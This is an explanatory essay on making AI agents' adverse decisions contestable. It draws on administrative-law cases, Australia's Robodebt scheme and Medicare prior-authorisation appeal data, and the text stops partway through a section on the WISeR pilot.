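# Designing AI agents' decisions so that the people affected can contest them

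## What it takes to contest a decision

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and changes things in the world through software tools, without anyone approving each step. Organisations now let agents refuse claims, suspend accounts, withhold money and change bookings. Many of these are adverse decisions, which take something from a person or refuse them something. Contesting such a decision means arguing to someone with the power to change it that it was wrong, and getting an answer. Public bodies have long had to let people contest their decisions, and administrative law, which governs these bodies, sets out in some detail what a person needs to do so.

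Suppose a washing machine leaks through the ceiling of the flat below. The downstairs neighbour claims for the damage from the upstairs owner's insurer, which uses an AI agent to decide such claims. The agent examines her photographs, looks up the policy, concludes that the stain is older than the leak, refuses the claim and cancels the builder it had booked. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The neighbour is the affected party, although she has never bought anything from the insurer.

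Suppose an insurer's AI agent rejects a woman's claim for a stain that she thinks is new. To contest the decision, she needs notice of what the agent decided and how to object. She needs the reasons, because arguing about the stain's age won't help if the claim was rejected over a missing form. She needs access to the record, which is whatever the insurer keeps about the decision so that someone else can check it later. She also needs a reviewer who can change the result and, if the reviewer agrees with her, a remedy, which here means the money and a builder.

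### Being heard before the money stops

Most of that list appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a dispute over welfare payments in New York City. Twenty recipients sued because officials had stopped their aid or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but as far as the Court could tell, nobody ever settled who was right.

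By the time the case reached the Court, the city had a procedure for stopping aid. A caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient, a letter gave the reasons for stopping aid, and the recipient had seven days to send in a written statement and ask a higher official to review the file. A full hearing came only after the payments had ended. The Court found no constitutional fault in the letter, but objected that recipients could not appear before the official who decided or question the witnesses against them. It held that before aid stopped, a recipient must have timely notice detailing the reasons, a chance to answer the evidence in person, and the right to bring a lawyer. The decision maker had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and briefly state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it.

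New York already repaid all the money wrongly withheld to anyone who won the later hearing, but the Court thought this came too late for people with nothing else to live on. It also refused to let caseworkers present the recipient's side, because they had usually gathered the facts against him. The same objection applies to an agent that judged the neighbour's photographs and then summarises her complaint for the person reviewing it.

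Justice Black dissented, largely over who should bear the cost of mistakes. He wrote that the ruling requires the government to keep paying people it does not owe until it has held a hearing, and that it will rarely get the money back. The majority conceded that the government probably would not recover the money, but held that the recipient's need outweighed the expense.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court did the same weighing and reached the opposite result. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively concluded his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not the strained back recorded in his file. The agency ended his benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that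 he was entitled to a *Goldberg*-style hearing before the payments stopped.

The Court turned him down and named three factors that decide how much procedure a person is due:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguard would cost.

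Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a person who lost them was more likely to have something else to live on. Disability cases also turned mostly on medical questions, which doctors could address well in written reports, whereas welfare cases often depended on whether an official believed someone. The Court acknowledged that the wait could cause hardship, since more than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing.

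In *Mathews*, the Court held that Eldridge didn't need an oral hearing before his benefits stopped. By then, he had already received a letter with reasons and an invitation to send more evidence, and the agency's procedure let a representative see everything in his file. The case therefore doesn't give deployers permission to act first and listen afterwards. A deployer whose agent refuses, cancels and notifies in the same second offers much less than the procedure the Court approved.

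The case is also an early example of how much reversal rates depend on which decisions are counted. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The rate was 12.2% across all denials of benefits, and 3.3% once the U.S. Supreme Court excluded reversals made at the quick reconsideration stage. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not controlling, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the agency had misjudged the evidence it had.

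### What reasons are for

Section 555(e) of the US *Administrative Procedure Act* requires a federal agency that denies a written application, petition or other request to give prompt notice, with only "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the grounds when the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier denial. The second exception is awkward for people contesting a decision, because someone who asks the agency to reconsider and loses may get no reasons. The section also covers only requests, so it would apply to a refused claim but not to an account that an agent suspends without warning.

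Public authorities in England have no general common-law duty to give reasons for their decisions, according to the Law Gazette, though fairness sometimes requires reasons even where no statute does. The Gazette cites *Doody*, a House of Lords case reported in 1994. Where a duty does exist, the leading account of what satisfies it is the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman in poor health, had lived for years in a mobile home on protected land without planning permission. A planning inspector finally granted permission, the council challenged his reasons as inadequate, and the Court of Appeal agreed that he should have written a much fuller analysis.

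The Lords restored the permission. In a passage reproduced in the Estates Gazette's *PP 2010/136* (2010), Lord Brown wrote that reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand why the matter was decided as it was and what the decider concluded on the main points in dispute. The inspector had needed only a few paragraphs to name what had changed since an earlier refusal (no alternative site was free any longer, and Mrs Porter's health had worsened considerably) and explain why that outweighed the policy. By this standard, "Your claim does not meet our criteria" would fail, but the insurer's agent could satisfy the neighbour's right to reasons with two sentences naming the marks in the photograph that suggested an old stain and the policy term that excludes old damage.

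People deciding whether to appeal most obviously need reasons. Planning authorities in England have long had to give reasons when they refuse permission, and in the UK Supreme Court's *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017) Lord Carnwath traced that duty to the applicant's right to appeal. According to an earlier judgment that the House of Lords relied on in *Porter*, poor reasons may do harm by leaving the reader in real doubt whether the decision was lawful. They may also leave a disappointed applicant unable to judge whether a different application would fare better, or an objector unable to tell what the decision means for later cases.

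Reviewers need reasons too. The central authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), which held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds that the record shows the agency acted on. The managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates such companies, was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders. It said it was only applying principles that courts had already laid down for people in positions of trust, but the Court found that courts had laid down no such rule. The Commission then cited its long experience of reorganisations, which might well have justified the order. The Court would not consider that experience because the Commission had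 not relied on it when it made the decision.

That rule matters more with language models, which can produce a plausible ground for almost any refusal in seconds, after the decision has been made. If the insurer's agent refused the claim because of the stain, the insurer should not be able to defend the refusal a month later on the ground that the form came in late. Unlike a court, a reviewer inside the insurer may have authority to decide the claim afresh on the new ground. If the reviewer does so, the insurer has made a new decision, and the neighbour needs new notice and another chance to answer.

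Justice Black dissented here as well. He found the Commission's grounds clear enough and complained that the Court was sending the case back for more words. Later events partly support him. The Commission reconsidered, gave new reasoning and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947. A person who successfully challenges the reasons for a decision gets a new decision, but it may reach the same result on better grounds.

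Even so, the duty to give reasons probably does some good before anyone appeals. A decider who has to write down the evidence and the rule may notice that they do not fit together. In *Goldberg* the Court wanted the decider to state reasons to show that the decision followed the rules and the evidence from the hearing. But the case for this benefit rests on argument, because none of these judgments includes data on how often writing reasons changes a decider's mind.

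### The record, the reviewer and the remedy

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (2016) covers several of the five needs. It gives every person the right to be heard before the Union's institutions take an individual measure against them, the right to see their own file, and the right to reasons. The right to see the file does not override legitimate confidentiality or professional and business secrets. In the United States, the Court in *Goldberg* also supported access to evidence, repeating an older principle that when a government action depends on facts, the person it injures must see the evidence so that they can try to show it is untrue.

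Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses the history of American regulation to explain why reviewers need a record instead of simply asking the decider. Expert agencies took on work that judges could not easily follow, and records and written reasons let courts check that work without becoming experts themselves. He distinguishes two things that an outsider must be able to find out: the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision, and which official or institution is responsible for it. When an agent makes the decision, responsibility can be harder to establish than the reasons, because the insurer, the firm that sold it the agent and the company that trained the underlying model may each say that another is responsible.

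A reviewer must be independent of the original decision and have the power to undo it. Under *Goldberg*, an official may have some prior knowledge of the case but may not have taken part in the decision under review. A lack of power is harder to notice. A footnote in *Mathews* records that, in Eldridge's scheme, federal examiners checked every decision by the state agency. An examiner who thought a worker was still disabled could only send the file back, and the agency could then make the same decision again. Much internal review, meaning reconsideration by the organisation that made the decision, could be similarly ineffective if the human reviewer can add a comment to the AI agent's file but cannot reopen the claim.

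If Eldridge had won, his remedy would have been full back payment. Article 41 requires the Union to make good any damage its institutions cause, and the commentary in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 41* cites Article 47 for the right to an effective remedy.

### Reasons and explanations

Computer scientists have put a great deal of work into explaining how AI systems arrive at their outputs, but such an explanation differs from a statement of reasons, which sets out the facts and the rule that are supposed to justify a decision. If the insurer sends the neighbour her own photograph with the influential pixels coloured red, she has an explanation, but she still does not know what the agent took the pixels to show, or which term of the policy makes that a ground for refusal. A well-drafted statement of reasons, in turn, may have nothing to do with how the agent reached its result,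 and then a reviewer applying *Chenery* would be assessing reasons that played no part in the decision.

In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) follow the legal scholar Sarra in holding that contesting a decision means engaging with its substance, which requires a description of the "how" and a justification of the "why". They define contestable AI as systems that stay open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, during design and development as well as after a decision. From a review of the research literature, they identify five features: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties scrutinise the system. Their list covers design in more detail than the lawyers' list but has no separate entry for a remedy.

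Some researchers offer "recourse", which is closely related to explanation but can mislead people more. It lists changes that would have turned a refusal into an acceptance, such as a higher income on a loan form. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) relays the criticism that this kind of recourse assumes the decision was correct. The neighbour wants to argue that the agent misread this leak, not learn how to photograph the next one. She may have evidence the agent never looked for, such as a dated picture of the ceiling from the week before. The workshop behind Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommended a right to raise such challenges against government systems. If the legal test is whether care is medically necessary, an applicant should be able to raise any factor relevant to necessity, whether or not the automated process considered it.

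### Why a private firm should listen

The main objection to all this is that most deployers are private firms, and these rules bind public bodies. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* apply constitutional limits on government, Section 555(e) binds federal agencies, and Article 41 binds the institutions of the European Union. The insurer in the example owes the neighbour nothing under any of them. Lyons and colleagues found little direct regulation of automated decisions in the private sector. The notable exception was the European Union's data protection law, whose Article 22 includes a right to contest some fully automated decisions.

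Legal scholars who favour a general right to contest AI decisions reply that the law has never separated public bodies from private firms so neatly. American statutes already make card issuers answer customers who dispute a charge, and set out a notice and counter-notice procedure for online platforms that remove material over copyright. European law makes search engines consider people's requests to delist results about them. These schemes differ a lot in quality, but they show that legislators can require private firms to hear very large numbers of objections.

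Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, observes that private companies now use AI to set and enforce rules that feel public to the people under them, although the public never authorised the companies to do so. As with government, people ask these companies for reasons they can follow and a credible second look at decisions. Abiri also cites Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008), an early argument that automation disrupts traditional procedural safeguards and that the law needs new ones suited to decisions made by code. Citron's argument concerns state administration, so it applies to private deployers only by analogy. The analogy is close, because a rule embedded in software is as hard for an insurance claimant to find as for a welfare recipient.

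This suggests that administrative law is a sensible design standard for the insurer, though it creates no new legal duty. The neighbour's five needs come from what contesting involves and would be the same if a ministry had refused her. Some of the doctrine should be adapted before it is applied to an insurer. In *Mathews* the U.S. Supreme Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of officials whom Congress had put in charge of the programme. An insurer choosing its own appeal procedure has no such mandate, and it saves money when claimants give up. Lyons and colleagues quote the legal scholar Kaminski's doubt that a company whose interests diverge from its users' will provide adequate process if left to fill in the details. They also describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which people who tried to appeal a platform's decision often had no instructions for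 doing so and complained of getting no answer.

### What is different about agents

Much of the writing on contesting automated decisions is about systems that take in a form and put out a score. The record of such a decision can consist of just the inputs, the model version, the score and the threshold. An agent's decision also depends on the choices it made along the way. The insurer's agent chose which photographs to open, which policy document to trust and when to stop looking, and a mistake in any of these choices could have caused the refusal. If it opened last year's policy by accident, a true statement about the stain would not reveal that error.

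Agents also act on their conclusions. A score has no effect until someone uses it, but the agent cancelled the builder straight away. By the time a reviewer sides with the neighbour, the builder may have no free day for six weeks. On paper, back payment made up for what welfare recipients had lost, because money is easy to return. A missed repair, a deleted file or a seat sold to someone else is not easy to undo. Under the first *Mathews* factor, that is a reason to hear the person before the agent acts, or at least to have the agent delay the steps it cannot reverse.

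An agent's decisions can also affect people who are not the deployer's customers. A policyholder's neighbour, for example, has no policy number, no login and no option in the insurer's complaints menu. Administrative law handles this better than customer service does, because its protections rarely depend on being a customer. Section 555(e) of the US Administrative Procedure Act protects any "interested person" who has made a request, Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers "every person", and English planning law lets objectors as well as applicants complain that reasons were inadequate. An appeal process that required a customer number would turn the neighbour away before she could explain her complaint.

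## Australia's Robodebt scheme: appeals that succeeded and did not stop the error

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, used tax records to calculate what people supposedly owed. Anyone who disagreed could ask the department to review its decision, and could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set a debt aside. Formally, welfare recipients had most of what a person needs to contest a decision, and some of them won. In March 2017 a tribunal member held that the department's method of calculation was unlawful, but the department kept using it for another 32 months.

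In July 2023, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes published its account of what went wrong (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

In Australia, a person's benefit depends on what she earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers, who reported a worker's pay over a year or a period of employment. The Commission described how the department used those figures, in passages collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. An automated system compared the employer's figure with what the recipient had declared, and the first version of the plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The department then required the recipient to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that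 figure evenly among the fortnights under review. Wherever the average was more than she could earn before losing benefit, the system raised a debt.

For example, a woman might work for 13 fortnights of the year, earning A$1,000 in each and claiming no benefits. In the other 13 she earns nothing, reports no earnings and receives benefits. If her employer's return covers the whole year, averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 for each. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$200 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, a total debt of A$2,600. She actually owes nothing, and both her own reports and her employer's were correct.

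If she had earned A$500 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, officials before Robodebt averaged income fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are a clear example, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

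The department had good reason to know this before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared debts calculated from averaged income with debts staff worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation.

The error predated automation, which made it much larger. Staff averaged incomes under a manual version of the scheme from July 2015, a year before the online system went live. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but the false debts continued because the people carrying out that step had to follow the same rule.

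### What the letters asked people to prove

The department gave recipients a gross income figure and a period of employment, which might not match the dates they had worked. A person cannot tell from a yearly total that the department will assign half of it to fortnights when she had no job. The woman in the example might recognise the A$13,000 and confirm it. The department averaged the income whether a recipient confirmed the figure or did not reply.

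Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could use legal powers to get details from employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to find evidence of what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned them at the time that they might need it. Those who could not faced the debt and possibly a 10% penalty, another A$260 in the example. A penalty required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income, and the Commission found that officials had assumed this from the average.

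In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The Commission concluded that a similar share of cases at full scale could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Some people could not reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Deanna Amato, whose case later helped end the scheme, did not know she had a debt because the department was writing to her old address.

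The department collected debts without waiting for anyone to settle whether they were owed. Whereas *Goldberg* had required a hearing before benefits stopped, the department gave current recipients 28 days from the notice of debt to arrange repayment, and then automatically withheld part of their benefits. It could also take former recipients' tax refunds, savings and wages, mostly through computer-generated notices.

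Internal review protected people poorly because staff often could not check the calculation. A Centrelink employee warned in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that the person or the employer had already supplied. A media statement dismissed the employee's claims as incorrect, but the Commission later treated the new manual step as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns. A welfare rights service described a similar problem to a parliamentary inquiry, in a passage reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog. Staff had noted on the record of the service's client, who had a brain injury, that debt recovery should pause during a review, but they could not get the automated process to apply the note.

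### Rulings that settled one debt at a time

People who reached the tribunal fared better. In 2016 and 2017 its members set aside some of the department's decisions that relied on averaging. The most important ruling came on 8 March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, he concluded that averaging was unlawful because an average was not enough evidence that a person owed anything.

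The department did not appeal. Its national manager of appeals later accepted before the Commission that not appealing amounted to admitting that Carney was right. But his ruling decided one person's debt and did not oblige the department to treat the next person differently. The tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, so another recipient with the same false debt could not find the ruling and cite it. Lawyers and journalists could not count how often the department was losing, so only the department and the tribunal were in a position to see the pattern.

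The appeals manager sent summaries of the tribunal cases to the department's chief counsel in April and May 2017. The May summaries included Carney's ruling, with a remark that there were no grounds for appeal. The chief counsel accepted before the Commission that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in such rulings. In February 2018 she emailed the department's new head about another of Carney's decisions, and the head replied, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel answered that the department had decided correctly on the information it had at the time.

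That answer would be good in many appeals because, as the Court noted in *Mathews*, claimants often win with evidence that the first decider never had. But Carney objected that the department had too little evidence to raise the debt in the first place. By blaming each defeat on evidence that arrived late, officials could keep losing appeals without reconsidering the method.

Other safeguards also failed. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials at Social Services withheld their 2014 legal advice and then misled him about it. In August 2018 the same department received draft advice on averaging from an outside law firm. It paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. It found that those deaths may have led to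 reviews of individual cases, but never to a substantive review of how the scheme raised debts.

In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later the department recalculated it. The Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a court ruling on averaging, and that the government took steps to avoid one in Amato's case too. An organisation that can correct any single decision can protect a bad rule by conceding to anyone who is about to have a court examine the rule.

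Amato's claim concerned a debt of A$2,754, the penalty and a tax refund that the government had seized, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). After its own senior lawyer, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaging was not legal, the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. It conceded Amato's case the following week, shortly before the hearing. The court's orders of 27 November, agreed by both sides, included a statement that the conclusion that she owed a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

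The correction reached people who had never appealed only after that. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. It also settled a class action on behalf of about 648,000 people for A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Another settlement followed in 2025 in a case called Knox. Parliament passed legislation on those payments in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks bills.

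### Whether a computer's letter is a decision

Every appeal against a Robodebt debt depended on there being a decision to appeal against. Meanwhile, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office persuaded the Federal Court of Australia that one of its letters did not contain a decision.

Mr Pintarich owed about A$822,000 in tax and A$344,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a computer-generated letter accepting a lump sum of about A$839,000, which supposedly included the interest. The office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he owed more. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, an officer had produced the letter from a bulk template and could not edit the wording or the interest calculation. Two of the three appeal judges held that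 the tax office had made no decision to cancel the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Justice Kerr dissented in the taxpayer's favour, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Pintarich wanted to keep a favourable letter, but the court's reasoning could also hurt someone challenging an unfavourable one. If courts review only decisions, and a decision requires someone to have thought about it, the more completely an organisation automates its work, the less courts can review. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, saw the case as raising doubts about whether traditional doctrines still suit automated government. The ruling probably does not cover every automated result, since the tax office was still considering the interest when the letter went out, and the later orders in Amato's case treated her debt as a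 decision.

A deployer can avoid the problem by letting people appeal against what happens to them. In the leaking washing machine example, the neighbour should be able to complain that the insurer's agent cancelled her builder, without first having to show that anyone decided to cancel him.

### How far Australian law has moved

The Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It said people affected should have a clear path to review, and departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, that they automate decisions and how the process works. Departments should also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Commission also wanted staff to hold off recovering a debt while a person disputes it, unless the law expressly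 authorises recovery.

The Australian Government accepted every recommendation, fully or in principle. The main one asked it only to "consider" legislation, so accepting it committed the government to very little. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. It was still considering a framework in August 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop one (Carolino, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, 2026).

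Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026, but Parliament has not passed it. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to notify people of automated decisions, give them meaningful explanations, and let staff override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and give the Ombudsman power to audit them.

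Chaney argued that the delay was already causing harm. In a speech reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she described an automated tool used to decide older people's care packages. For most of a year its results were final, and staff could not override those they believed were wrong. The government allowed corrections after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and pressure from the Senate, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect".

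Some narrower rules exist. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make administrative decisions under legislation. That should help prevent another *Pintarich*, though an authorised system can still apply a bad rule. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Such a general statement would not have told Amato that she had a debt or how the department had calculated it.

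### A duty to look for the same error elsewhere

To address the tribunal's ignored rulings, the Commission recommended that officials identify the significant ones and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal's successor publish those with wider importance. Neither measure directly helps someone who never opens the letter, but publication would have helped lawyers, who could have cited Carney's ruling in the next case. Telling senior staff might have changed less. The chief counsel knew of the ruling by May 2017, and the Commission found that the department's then head had stopped work on legal advice about averaging in January 2017, fearing that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful.

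When a person wins an appeal, the deployer should therefore also have to find out whether the same error affected decisions about anyone else, and correct them without waiting for more appeals.

1. The reviewer records whether the person won because of new evidence, a slip confined to her case, or a rule, data source or instruction that the deployer also used in other cases.
2. If other cases share the fault, the deployer must either challenge the ruling by a fixed date or accept it. Until then, it stops making adverse decisions on that basis and pauses collection on old ones.
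3. Once the ruling stands, the deployer searches its records for every decision with the same fault, decides those cases again, and tells the people affected.

An organisation's chance to challenge a ruling reduces much of the risk that a single reviewer could wrongly force it to reopen hundreds of thousands of cases. If the department had thought Carney was mistaken in 2017, it could have appealed and obtained an answer that applied more widely. It eventually reopened the cases anyway, after raising false debts for another two and a half years.

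The duty may also tempt a deployer to concede quietly before any reviewer can rule, as the department tried to do with Masterton. The duty should therefore apply whenever a deployer changes an adverse decision after a complaint, including when it settles or calls the change a goodwill gesture.

Finding the other cases will often be harder with AI agents than with Robodebt, where the department used the same division in every averaged debt. If the insurer's agent refused the neighbour's claim because it opened last year's policy, the insurer can look for other claims in which the agent opened that document, provided it kept a list of what the agent read. If the agent misjudged a stain, the insurer has nothing so definite to search for, but it could have a person re-examine a sample of the claims the agent refused because of old stains, and reopen the rest if the same misjudgement keeps turning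 up.

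## Medicare prior authorisation: denials that are seldom appealed and often reversed

Under prior authorisation, a health insurer will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval beforehand. Insurers use it to control costs and to avoid paying for treatments that do little good. In the United States it leads to millions of adverse decisions a year, and insurers increasingly use AI to review the requests. Many American health insurers have to report how often people win their appeals, whereas during Robodebt only the department and the tribunal could see this.

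The reports cover three main kinds of insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal programme that mainly insures people aged 65 and over. Medicaid insures people on low incomes, often through private companies called managed care insurers. The Affordable Care Act (ACA) created the Marketplaces, where people can buy their own insurance. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, sets the reporting rules.

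In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Marketplaces, a patient or doctor who disagrees with a denial first appeals to the insurer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to external review, meaning reconsideration by a body independent of the organisation that made the decision. Medicaid and the Marketplaces have no such automatic step. States may offer external review to Medicaid patients, but most do not, according to *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, from the health policy research organisation KFF. Even in the states that do, few patients use it.

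### Few appeals, many reversals

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the fullest figures. Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%). In a partial denial, an insurer might approve 10 therapy sessions when the doctor asked for 14. Of the denials, 11.5% were appealed, and insurers wholly or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of those appeals.

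That is roughly 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded at least in part. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials. The overturn rate alone cannot show how many of those were also wrong, because people may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of CVS Health's denials but only 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Centene had the second-highest denial rate and reversed 95.5% of appealed denials. An insurer that reverses nearly all appealed denials is either making poor first decisions or collecting the evidence for them poorly.

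KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, for 2025. They cover only the largest insurers but include Medicaid and the Marketplaces. The table also gives 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, which then required prior authorisation for only a few services.

| Programme | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned |
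|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, 2025 | 12% | not available | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, 2025 | 14% | not available | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace, large insurers, 2025 | 18% | not available | 43% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

The figures in the first two rows are not comparable enough to show that Medicare Advantage insurers became much less willing to reverse their denials between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 figures pool all insurers' decisions, while the 2025 figures exclude urgent requests and cover insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members. For 2025, insurers also had to publish only percentages, not the number of appeals, so KFF averaged the percentages, weighted by each insurer's membership.

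That averaging can change the result greatly. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One decides 900 appeals and overturns the denial in 90% of them, while the other decides 100 and overturns 40%. Pooling their appeals gives an overturn rate of 85%, but averaging by membership gives 65%. Real insurers differ similarly. Kaiser, which had very few appeals in 2024, overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, while Centene overturned more than 90%.

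### Why insurers reverse so many denials

The three 2025 overturn rates are easier to compare with one another because KFF calculated them in the same way. The Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had already noticed a large gap between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid, and suggested that automatic external review might help explain it. A Medicare Advantage insurer knows that an outsider will review any denial it upholds, so it has a reason to look carefully and reverse a weak denial early, while a Medicaid insurer can usually expect its own decision to be the last. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* also noted that CMS checks a sample of Medicare Advantage denials every year, and recommended that states do the same in Medicaid.

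Overturn rates may be high because doctors leave a scan or a record of earlier treatment out of the first request, and insurers approve the request once the document arrives. The first denial may then have been reasonable on the evidence available, as with the reversals in *Mathews*. But missing documents can explain the gap between programmes only if doctors leave them out more often in Medicare Advantage, and KFF's figures do not show whether they do.

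Figures from individual insurers partly support each side. Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the Marketplaces, which fits the Inspector General's explanation. But UnitedHealth overturned 81% in Medicaid, which had no automatic review, and Kaiser overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage, which did. Automatic forwarding is probably one of several influences, along with differences in the patients and treatments each programme covers. CMS could learn much more by requiring insurers to report why they reversed each denial, especially whether the doctor had sent new information.

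There is some evidence of plain error in the denials. In June 2026 the Inspector General reported that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* from the American Medical Association (AMA), a doctors' organisation that campaigns on the issue. The Inspector General took this as a sign that insurers had first denied some patients care they needed. The AMA's *Prior Authorization* summarises an older audit, which found that 13% of denied requests met traditional Medicare's coverage rules.

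### A refusal that nobody can appeal yet

On 1 January 2026, CMS greatly expanded prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot covers more than a dozen treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company reviews the requests, and CMS encourages it to use AI.

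Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection for his back. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends a request and the medical records to Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio. The doctor can also send them to the company that normally processes Medicare claims there, which forwards them to Innovaccer. If the request lacks something basic, such as a valid Medicare number, Innovaccer dismisses it without considering the medical question. Otherwise it uses software and clinicians to check the records against Medicare's existing coverage rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

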